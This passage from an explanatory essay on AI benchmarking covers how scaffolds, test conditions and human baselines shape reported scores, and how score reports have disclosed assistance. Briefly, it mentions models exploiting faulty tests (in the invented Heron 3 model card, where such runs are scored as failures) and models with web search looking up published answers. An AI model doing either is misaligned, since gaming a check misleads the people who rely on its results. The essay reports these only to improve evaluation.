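Few leaderboards come close to testing every model with every scaffold, because teams usually submit their own scaffold with one or two models. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. When such an entry does well, the data can't show whether the model or the scaffold is responsible, so the split between them depends largely on the assumptions of the statistical method.

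Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 entries in which every model appeared with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. He also analysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, which had many more such overlaps.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 entries | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping entries | 81% | 14% | 5% |
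| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 entries | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The 81% is uncertain, with an interval from 54% to 93%, but the model's share in the Terminal-Bench result is also high and has a much narrower interval (82% to 93%). The SWE-bench entries date from October 2023 to September 2026, though, and comparing models from several generations makes a large share for the model likely, for the same reason that including Haiku does in the GAIA data. Teams also chose which scaffold to use with which model, so these shares don't measure how scores would change if the pairings changed.

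One scaffold name can also cover several versions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that three entries from the company EPAM, with the same scaffold name and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. If the scaffold improved between submissions, an analysis that identifies scaffolds by name will count the improvement as noise or interaction.

### Taking out one part at a time

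To find out which parts of a scaffold are worth keeping, developers often remove one component and run the test again, which is called an ablation. A July 2026 test of a commercial agent for business tasks did this for its verification step, in which small, specially trained models check an answer before the system commits to it. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the whole system scored 91.25%, 11 points more than its base model's 80.25%. The verification step contributed only 1.5 of those points. Most of the gain came from the rest of the scaffold and from specialist models.

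The verifier caught about 20% of errors, and the system fixed about 75% of those, so it repaired about 15% of all errors. In a system that gets 10% of tasks wrong, that adds 1.5 points to the score. In one that gets 40% wrong, it would add 6 points if the catch and fix rates were the same. How much a component adds therefore depends on what the rest of the system already does. It can also depend on which model runs the component. Most of the repairs disappeared when the model that wrote the answers also checked them.

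Removing parts one at a time can be misleading when two of them do the same job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retry rule adds 4 points by itself, a checker adds 4 by itself, and together they add 5. Removing either one from the full system lowers the score by only 1 point, so a developer might conclude that neither matters and delete both. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on 45 difficult software tasks. The model can probably edit files through the command line and use the other tools when the command line is missing, though it is also possible that neither tool is useful.

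Testing combinations of components would show whether the effect of one depends on another. Five components that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a plan to test 16 of them, chosen to separate the effects of each component and the interaction between each pair, assuming that interactions among three or more components are negligible. The experiment will test each chosen combination with two models, so it can also show whether a component helps one model more than the other.

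### Whether rankings survive

Someone choosing a model may not need the exact variance shares if the same model scores highest with every scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The Online Mind2Web estimate is especially uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.58.

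How closely model rankings agree on a benchmark can also depend on which scaffolds the tester compares. On CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found that models that ranked higher with the benchmark's own agent tended to rank lower with Claude Code. On GAIA, only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, changed much less.

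More encouragingly, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that rankings on eight benchmarks stayed roughly the same when the scaffold changed, even though the scores didn't. It suggests that most scaffolds may not favour particular models, so the few exceptions have little effect on the average. In Bulut's Terminal-Bench data, ability estimates for 25 models from other scaffolds correlated 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2, a standard reference scaffold.

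Much of this disagreement probably comes from how similar the models are. A scaffold that favours one model by 5 points can reverse a 2-point lead but not a 30-point one. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and ran each twice with three scaffolds on 100 software tasks.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
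|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model again scores highest under each scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models under each pair of scaffolds, the models' order reversed in 6 of 9 cases, but 3of those reversals involve a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. In Bulut's overlapping SWE-bench data, where the models differed more, the order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons.

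Zhang and colleagues report that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. *MedicalHarness* (2026) shows that both averages in such a ratio include the interaction, so the ratio doesn't isolate the scaffold's own effect. Splitting the scores in the table as in the first example gives 3% to the model, 88% to the scaffold, and 9% to interaction and noise. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built the minimal scaffold without retries or any way to shorten old context, but the scaffold's share would still be about 71% without the minimal scaffold. The model's share is therefore so small mainly because the three models are similar.

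### Why some experiments find little effect

The best evidence that scaffolds matter little comes from Liu and Han, who ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same pairings unchanged, which few earlier comparisons had done. On the 45 difficult software tasks, switching scaffolds changed 13% of outcomes in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. The scaffolds' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, and those differences could all be due to chance.

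Some pairings did show large effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks. One likely reason is that OpenCode didn't let the model continue after a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the difficult tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Averaging over models hides these effects, just as it hides most of the difference between models A and B in the invented example.

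Other studies found larger scaffold effects partly because the scaffolds they compared differed more in quality. All three of Liu and Han's scaffolds are mature products, and METR likewise found little difference between Claude Code and its own simple loop when both ran Claude Opus 4.5. A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can affect scores far more. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. If a tester's baseline scaffold is poorly connected, fixing the connection will look like a large scaffold effect.

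The scaffold's effect on scores also depends on the type of task, so results from one type are weak evidence about another. A capable model can do most software repair with a command line, which all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds provided. But GAIA questions may require web pages, spreadsheets and other files that scaffolds handle differently. In ARC-AGI-3, scores depended heavily on how the scaffold handled the model's memory.

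Managing memory and tokens well matters more when the budget is tight. Liu and Han cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to reading 20,000 tokens at a time. The gain might have been small with a higher limit. Liu and Han also found that, with GLM-5.3-Flash, their most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest and solved about as many tasks. Gundlach and colleagues measured performance for a given price, so a difference like this would count as a scaffold effect in their analysis but not in a comparison of accuracy alone.

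Training can make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the scores of the same models before that training changed much less. This dependence could also be why Planner-Actor-Rater clearly helped Anthropic's models on GAIA but not the other companies' models, although Starace's experiment can't test that explanation.

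A tester who wants to divide a score between model and scaffold should therefore choose scaffolds that people might use, check that each one works properly with the benchmark, and repeat some runs unchanged. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models with two scaffolds. That minimum is enough to reveal a strong interaction like the one in the invented example, but not to estimate how models would rank across scaffolds in general. A company that has already settled on a scaffold only needs to compare the models using that scaffold.

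## Comparing people and models under matched conditions

A company that has chosen a model and a scaffold may next ask whether the system does a job better than its staff. The answer depends on what the staff and the system were each allowed during the test, because test conditions affect people's scores as well as models'.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for questions about images. In the main study, which was run online, 100 people each answered 240 two-option questions from ten benchmarks. The conditions differed in how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

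| Time with the image | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models that took the same questions, 13 outscored the people in the first row, but only 6 outscored those in the last. An 80-millisecond glimpse is an unusually harsh condition that few people would accept as a human baseline. But the last two rows differ only in whether people knew the question before they looked, and knowing it raised their scores by 5 points.

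### Performance and competence

Test conditions can also hide an ability almost completely. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, consists of questions about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in their best condition, where guessing would give 50%. They answered a sample of the questions, which may have been harder than average, but they also had fewer options to choose from. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A model that outscored these participants may have done so because it could see the details more clearly.

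In a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone used an older distinction between competence, which is what someone or something is capable of, and performance, which is what they show under particular conditions. A person who misses a tiny road sign on a small screen may still be competent at recognising road signs. Similarly, a model that works out the rule of a game may be competent at it even if it fails because the scaffold drops its earlier reasoning.

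Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which superficial limits don't decide the result. A tester can put the machine's limits on people, for example by showing them an image for 80 milliseconds, or put people's limits on the machine. A tester can also give each side a version of the task that suits it, for example by letting people zoom in on the image.

Identical conditions are easier to describe and check, but they can be very unfair. If a tester gave both people and models an ARC-AGI-3 grid as a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each cell, the conditions would be identical, but most people would fail. Giving people a picture and the model a list is fairer, but the tester has to judge which differences are superficial, and hoping for a certain result may bias that judgement. A company deciding whether to replace a process only needs to test each side under its own working conditions,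 even if those are unequal.

Some conditions are easy to match, such as the questions, the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Others can be formally identical but affect people and models differently. A one-hour limit is not equivalent for a person and a model that can write pages of reasoning in a minute. A code interpreter helps programmers but is useless to most other people. Paying people for right answers makes them try harder, while the nearest equivalent for a model may be a prompt asking it to check its work. Prior practice can't be matched, because people have had years of school and work, while models have been trained on more text than anyone could read, possibly including the test.

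### The people who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tries to test people and models under the same procedure. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, it tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. (The benchmark's paper reports 486 participants, while *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.) Like the models, they knew which actions were available and that the goal was to win, but nobody explained the rules or mentioned AI. They had one attempt at each game and had to stop after 30 minutes. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

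The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's action count, but found that one lucky early choice could then determine the baseline.

People who didn't complete a level don't affect its baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people try a level and five complete it, in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 40, so a model that takes 40 actions gets 100% for the level, even though half the people never finished it. On the 25 public games, only 145 of the 342 recorded human attempts, or 42%, solved the whole game. All ten people who tried R11L solved it, compared with 2 of the 14 who tried BP35. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person would solve far fewer of them.

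However, the choice of games favours people. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people had solved, but had no such rule for models.

With the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it learns these games efficiently, though the conditions weren't quite equal. People earned the $5 bonus for solving a game, not for using fewer actions, so some of them may have explored more than they needed to. The models weren't told to use few actions either.

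Memory is harder to match. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, a model can keep written notes but loses its private reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions because it preserves that reasoning, although it may also give the model a more exact record of earlier grids than a person could remember.

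The human testers also had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats Astra's runs with code tools as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with the human results. Giving the testers a code interpreter wouldn't have made the comparison fair, because few members of the public could write a maze-searching program in 30 minutes. To compare people and models that can both use code, ARC Prize would need to test programmers and give them more time.

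### Doctors with and without references

Two versions of a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a scaffold for medical diagnosis, show how much one aid can change a comparison. The first version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes MAI-DxO as one model playing a panel of five doctors, who propose diagnoses, challenge them and choose tests. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty. Each case began with a short summary. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a single diagnosis. Another model, which had the full case file, supplied only the information requested.

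The 21 doctors in the 2025 study were all generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors normally have such help. But the cases are online, so a search could have found the answers, and some search engines show AI-generated summaries. The doctors got 19.9% of cases right and MAI-DxO got about 80%.

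*Science* published a new version in October 2026, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time, one result came from doctors who could use textbooks and search the web. The 2026 figures in the table come from a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

| Study | What doctors could use | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
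| 2025 | No references | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| 2026 | No references | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| 2026 | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% | 47 |

Letting doctors use references closed almost a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO, provided that the two groups of doctors were similar and saw equally hard cases. MAI-DxO scored nearly four times as high as doctors without references and 2.3 times as high as doctors with them. That is still a large advantage, but the 61-point gap is between the system and doctors working from memory.

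The 14-point improvement could also overstate how much references help with a new patient. If the doctors could find the published cases, some may have looked up the answer, as models with web search have done. Models may also have seen the cases during training. In 2025, MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones. Most of the newest cases came out after the models' training data ended, so memorisation probably explained little of its score. Newer models have later training data, so the same check would need newer cases.

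Neither study included specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team. The panel of five in MAI-DxO does not appear to give the AI system much of an unfair advantage over a single doctor, since OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel. The panel mainly reduced the cost of the tests ordered. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) likewise reports that much of the system's improvement since then came from better underlying models.

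The gap was smaller on cases from American emergency departments, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Those cases are more typical of everyday medicine, but the test was a simulation, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* includes a similar warning about a different paper, published in *Science*. The paper's press release said that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the AI had suggested possible diagnoses as a second opinion and hadn't made decisions in real time or managed patients.

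### The same total from different questions

Even under well-matched conditions, a person and a model can get the same total score by answering different questions correctly. Test designers can detect this by checking for differential item functioning. A question functions differently for two groups if members of each with the same overall ability, usually judged by total score, have different chances of getting it right. For example, a wordy mathematics question may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

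Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, treated chatbots as one of the groups. They used a 22-question multiple-choice chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students, and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

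For each question, the researchers fitted

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{right}) = b_0 + b_1 R + b_2 G + b_3 (R \times G)$$

$R$ is how many of the other questions the test taker got right, and $G$ is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If the question works the same way for both groups, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are zero. A positive $b_2$ with $b_3$ at zero means chatbots do better on the question than students with the same $R$. If $b_3$ isn't zero, the difference between the groups depends on $R$.

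This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions, some in favour of chatbots and some in favour of students. The table shows six of the chemistry questions. The last row averages the published results for all 22.

| Chemistry question | What it required | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting diagrams or labels of a solution | 92% | 48% |
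| 14 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Seeing what it implies that gas volumes were measured under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 87% |
| 16 | Tracking a concentration through several changes | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| All 22 | | 71% | 76% |

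Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well on questions with formal rules and avoided wrong options designed to catch common misconceptions, while students did better on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The point about long calculations is doubtful, because chatbots found question 16 easy although it also has several steps. The experts also knew which group each question favoured before they analysed it, and they didn't examine the unflagged questions for comparison.

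A second, simpler statistical method also found a difference on all 20 questions that the first method flagged, but in the opposite direction each time. This looks more like a labelling mistake than a real disagreement, and the percentages in the table support the first method.

The number of flagged questions may be too high because the 120 chatbot answer sheets for each test came from only six models and so aren't independent. The researchers checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students. This check couldn't reveal the problem, because the students' answer sheets didn't include sets of 20 near-copies as the chatbots' did. Newer models may also have different strengths and weaknesses.

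Still, gaps of 40 or 50 points in both directions are hard to dismiss, and they make equal total scores difficult to interpret. Suppose a hypothetical test has ten questions about diagrams and ten about rules. A student gets eight of each right, while a chatbot gets six of the diagram questions and all ten of the rule questions right, so both score 16. On a new test with 15 diagram questions and five rule questions, the student would probably score 16 again and the chatbot 14. With five diagram questions and 15 rule questions, the chatbot would probably score 18. Whether the chatbot is better at chemistry than the student depends on the mix of questions, and a teacher can't assume that a chatbot good at one kind is also good at the other, as she often could with a student.

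The method also relies on a total score, since it uses scores on the rest of the test to decide which students and chatbots are equally able. If chatbots have an advantage on some questions, matching on the total makes them look weaker on the others. Researchers can match on only the questions that show no difference, but nearly half of the chemistry questions were flagged, so not many would remain.

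### Checking a human baseline

Readers often can't tell how a human score was obtained. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports introducing visual question benchmarks; 52 gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first and view the image at their own pace, and giving them the same answer options as the model. If small details matter, people should be able to zoom in, or the report should describe the score as limited by the display.

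*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. It recommends that developers report how many people took part in any human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use and how the human test differed from the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

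The checklist below applies this advice to Microsoft's 2025 study. The last column gives the likely effect of each condition on the 60-point gap.

| What to check | Doctors | AI system | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 21 generalists | o3 with MAI-DxO | Wider than with specialists |
| Cases | The 56 newest | All 304 | Slightly narrower, as AI systems tended to do better on the 56 |
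| Practice | Median of 12 years' experience | Scaffold developed on the other 248 cases | Probably wider |
| Aids | No online sources or AI | Prompts and roles designed with doctors | Wider; references were worth about 14 points in 2026 |
| Time and incentives | No time limit, but a request to complete as many cases as possible | No similar pressure | Possibly wider |
| Attempts | One diagnosis | One diagnosis, though an 85.5% version combined several runs | None for the 80% score |
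| Interface | Text chat | Text | Wider if doctors rely on seeing the patient |
| Scoring | o3, using doctors' marking criteria | The same | Probably small, judging by doctors' checks of 112 diagnoses |

Most of the differences put the doctors at a disadvantage. The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO solved far more of these published cases than generalists working alone without references. To claim that it diagnoses better than doctors in practice, Microsoft would need to compare it with doctors who have their usual references and can consult specialists. The comparison would also need to include patients with minor complaints or nothing wrong. The 304 cases had none, so they couldn't show how often the system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person.

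## Reporting scores so readers can see what help was given

Readers can check a comparison like Microsoft's only if the report states what help each side had. Disclosing this harms nobody when the test-taker is a model, but it can reveal a person's disability. American testing organisations argued for years over whether to publish what help test-takers had.

### The asterisk on the SAT

Until 2003, the College Board flagged SAT scores earned under nonstandard conditions, usually with extra time, by putting an asterisk beside them. Flagging affected about 2% of the 2 million students who took the test each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted*.

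The change followed Breimhorst v. ETS, a lawsuit against the Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT for the College Board. As part of a settlement, ETS and the plaintiffs set up an expert panel. Four of its six voting members explained why flagging should end in *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002). They started from the College Board's statement that the SAT didn't measure speed. If so, a time limit that holds back slow readers adds construct-irrelevant variance, and a dyslexic student's extra-time score may be more accurate than her standard-time score.

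The two sides disagreed most about whether extra-time scores predict college grades as well as standard scores do. Gregg and colleagues had draft results for students with learning disabilities who had taken the SAT with extra time. Women's first-year grades were almost exactly what their scores predicted, while men's were 0.21 standardised units lower than predicted. The SAT also overpredicted the grades of African-American men, by 0.22, but nobody flagged their scores. Gregg and colleagues concluded that the College Board was flagging a group of people rather than an accommodation.

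That comparison shows that the College Board was inconsistent if it flagged scores for overprediction alone, but not that extra time leaves the meaning of a score unchanged. A standard-time score can overpredict for reasons unrelated to test conditions, so a similar error in another group isn't evidence about extra time.

A better argument is that the college grades may have been too low. Nobody knew whether the students had also received extra time in their college exams. If they hadn't, the SAT could have measured their ability correctly and the exams could have understated it. Gregg and colleagues wanted a study of students who had extra time on both the SAT and their college exams, which no one had done. Colleges also rarely use the SAT alone. *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities* (Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara, 2002), the published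 version of the research, found in a fairly small sample that adding school grades removed the overprediction for men, while women did better than predicted.

The panel's testing specialists were less confident than its conclusion suggests. When asked whether scores with and without extra time were comparable, they answered "not sure" and "no", according to Carolina Journal's *SAT Changes Fuel Policy Debate*. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* ruled out a flag when there was credible evidence that scores were comparable. Without such evidence, testers should describe the modification, "if permitted by law". Gregg and colleagues found evidence on both sides and called the results on prediction equivocal, so a literal reading of the rule favoured disclosure. But they reversed the burden of proof by asking for proof that the scores were *not* comparable.

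They treated doubt this way partly for social reasons. Most students who asked for extra time had a learning disability, so colleges could in effect infer one from the asterisk. Gregg and colleagues wrote that this discouraged students from asking for time they needed, and that colleges admitted too few students with flagged scores. The College Board accepted the recommendation in 2002. The ACT's owner followed two weeks later, according to Education Next's *Disabling the SAT*.

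Education Week's *Special Education* (2002) reports that College Board officials had worried that students who didn't need extra time would ask for it once scores were no longer flagged. Education Next's *Unflagged SATs* reports that in 2004, the first full year without flags, average scores under special conditions rose by 8 points in verbal and 7 in mathematics, while scores under standard conditions didn't improve. Some students may have asked for time they didn't need, and able students who had avoided the asterisk may have started asking for time they had always needed, which was the purpose of the change. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

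### The LSAT consent decree

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) kept flagging LSAT scores for another decade. In its reports, it told law schools to interpret a flagged score "with great sensitivity and flexibility" and left out the percentile rank, according to Blueprint Prep's *What California's Ruling on Accommodated LSATs Means*. A law school therefore learned that something was different about the applicant but got little help interpreting her score.

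California sued the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) in 2012, and the federal government joined the case. The *Consent Decree*, agreed in May 2014 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required LSAC to permanently stop flagging scores earned with extra time and to give "the same information on test score reports for all candidates". LSAC paid $7.73 million, none of it for flagging. It denied the allegations and no judge ruled on them, so the decree doesn't settle whether American law forbids flagging in general.

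LSAC had better evidence than the College Board. *Predictive Validity of Accommodated LSAT Scores* (Thornton, Reese and Pashley, 2002) used data from 168 law schools over five years. Extra-time scores tended to predict higher first-year grades than students went on to get. Scores earned with other accommodations but standard time were comparable to scores earned without accommodations.

A later LSAC study found the same, according to a passage lsat4life quotes in the admissions-forum post *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*. The study also found that these students' undergraduate grades overpredicted their law-school grades. Extra time on the LSAT can't have inflated their undergraduate grades, so part of the shortfall may come from law school itself, for example from exams with tighter time limits. But the students' class rank fell much further from their LSAT rank than from their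 undergraduate rank, which suggests that the LSAT score also accounts for part of the shortfall. In an analysis that appears in TaxProf Blog's *Muller*, law professor Derek Muller also asks why extra time helps on the LSAT but not necessarily in law-school exams, and calls for more research.

The question now affects many more applicants. Approved requests for extra time on the LSAT rose from 5,802 in 2018–19 to 27,186 in 2024–25, according to *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2026). The end of flagging may have contributed, but the decree also made approval easier. For example, applicants who had received extra time on another admissions test usually needed only proof of that.

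In 2024–25, quarterly average scores ranged from 154 to 158 for test takers with accommodations and from 150 to 154 for those without. Kelly and Morgan warn that accommodations may not have caused the difference. Among people who took the test twice, the most common gain was 7 points for those who had an accommodation only the second time and 2 points for those who had one both times. Kelly and Morgan suggest that the first group's original scores may have been too low. But people who do unusually badly are also more likely to seek an accommodation, and many of them would have improved anyway.

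### When to mark a score

Both disputes support the principle that a tester should mark a score when help has changed what the score measures, not merely because conditions differed. Large print on the LSAT lets someone see the questions, so the score needs no mark. If software did the reasoning in the LSAT's logic questions, the score would no longer measure the applicant's reasoning, and a law school would need to know that.

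The principle isn't enough when nobody is sure whether the help changed what the score means, as with extra time. The burden of proof should then depend on the harm that marking the score could do. If a mark would expose a disability, the tester should have good evidence that the score means something different before marking it. If it would expose nothing private, the tester should disclose the help unless there is good evidence that it made no difference. A tester can also avoid the problem by giving everyone enough time, since there is then no difference to mark.

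When people work with AI, the case for marking their scores as assisted is usually stronger. Woodworth and colleagues say nobody can assume that scores for AI-assisted and unassisted work mean the same thing: "That equivalence must be argued." But if a whole class wrote an essay with the same assistant, readers learn nothing about any one student from the label "with AI".

Labelling a result "with AI" is unfair if only disabled students had the AI. A university can avoid this by labelling the task instead of the student. A student who dictates a history exam gets the same label as her classmates, because dictation doesn't change what the exam tests. If she needs AI to outline her argument, and the exam tests outlining, her result means something different from theirs. The university could then offer everyone an AI-assisted version of the task, so that the label doesn't single her out. An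 employer might still undervalue work marked "with AI", which is a reason to report an unassisted result next to it.

Reports of model scores should by default disclose every setting that could noticeably change the score, even if nobody has shown that it did. The main exceptions are details that would leak private test questions or help someone cause harm. Marking a student's score to show that help was given can reveal a disability or discourage the student from using useful tools, but neither concern applies to a model. A model's developer may have commercial reasons for secrecy, but they are much weaker than a student's claim to privacy.

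### What testers of models disclose now

ARC Prize comes close to this default. Its policy is to report results from its two harnesses separately, "clearly label the harness used for each result", and declare any tool use. It publishes the settings for each model and replays of its ARC-AGI-3 games, so readers can see what the model did. If it leaves out a reasoning level, for example because of repeated timeouts, it explains why. Without such disclosure, a tester could leave out poor results and readers wouldn't know.

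When people repeat a score away from the page where it was first reported, they may leave out what help the model had. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-6 Astra's top score in a sentence that didn't mention the harness. ARC Prize lets developers display a badge beside verified scores, but its badge rules don't require the name of the harness. Requiring it would be an easy improvement.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a reporting framework for AI agents that separates the contributions of the model, the scaffold and the "world reference", the outside information a system can draw on. The third category is useful because testers easily overlook it. Suppose a system proves a theorem after finding a key lemma in a library of formal proofs. The model and scaffold may be unchanged since last year, while the library has grown. The framework's template has four headings: Identity,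 Policy, Budget and Trace. The paper applies the framework to public reports that AI had solved open mathematical problems, and finds that they lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft of a voluntary guide to benchmark testing. One of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a response to the consultation, praises the draft for treating the scaffold as a setting of the test and for covering both limits on tokens, time and cost and rules for when an agent should stop.

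An international network of government AI testers published its own best practices in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026), but they don't cover interpreting results or testing agents. The document refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol for matters such as scaffold design. Scaffolds and tools can change scores most in tests of agents, so a tester who follows only the network's document will omit much of what a reader needs to know.

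### A sample student record

The student and all the figures in this record are invented. Every student in the course did both tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Essay on two unseen historical sources | Essay on four unseen historical sources |
| Conditions | Supervised, two hours, no internet | Supervised, three hours, no other internet access |
| AI available | None | The university's assistant, September 2026 version, for any purpose |
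| Result | 58 out of 100 (pass mark 50) | 81 out of 100 (pass mark 60) |
| Other evidence | None | Found three of four errors planted in an AI summary; chat log kept for one year |
| Claim supported | She can argue from historical sources on her own at a pass level | She can write a strong essay with this assistant and notices many of its errors |
| Claim not supported | How well she works with AI | How well she writes alone, or with a different assistant |

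The record doesn't give an average because an average could hide a failure in one of the tasks. It also doesn't report the 23-point difference as her gain from AI, because the tasks weren't equally difficult and the difference between one person's two scores is unreliable.

The student dictated the first essay because of a wrist injury. The record leaves this out, since dictation didn't change what the exam measured.

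A transcript may have room for only one line per result. "History essay, supervised, without AI: 58" fits on one line, and an employer can learn much more from it than from "History: 58".

### A sample model card entry

Developers often publish test results in a model card, a document that describes a model and its limits. This entry is for an invented model, Heron 3.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
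| Version | Heron 3, weights of 4 September 2026; tested 20–24 October 2026 |
| Test | 200 private software repair tasks |
| Tools | Command line and file editor; no web access |
| Scaffold | The developer's product scaffold, version 2.1, which keeps private reasoning and summarises old context |
| Budget | High reasoning level; up to 2 million tokens and $5 per attempt |
| Attempts | One per task, with no feedback on whether the repair worked |
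| Elicitation effort | Two engineers worked for three weeks on 60 separate practice tasks; the last week added 1 point |
| Log checks | A language model screened every log and people read 60; two runs that exploited faulty tests count as failures |
| Score | 74% (95% interval 68% to 80%) |
| Range across scaffolds | 58% with a minimal shared scaffold, 69% with an open-source one, 74% with the developer's own |
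| Other conditions | 52% with a $1 limit; 86% if any of five attempts counts |
| Claim supported | With this scaffold and budget, Heron 3 repairs about three-quarters of faults like these at the first attempt |
| Claim not supported | That 74% is the most it can do, or that it would score 74% in other software |

Leaving out a single field can mislead a reader even if every published number is correct. Suppose the developer advertises the 86% and doesn't mention the five attempts. A company that uses only the model's first repair would expect 14 failures in every 100 faults but get about 26.

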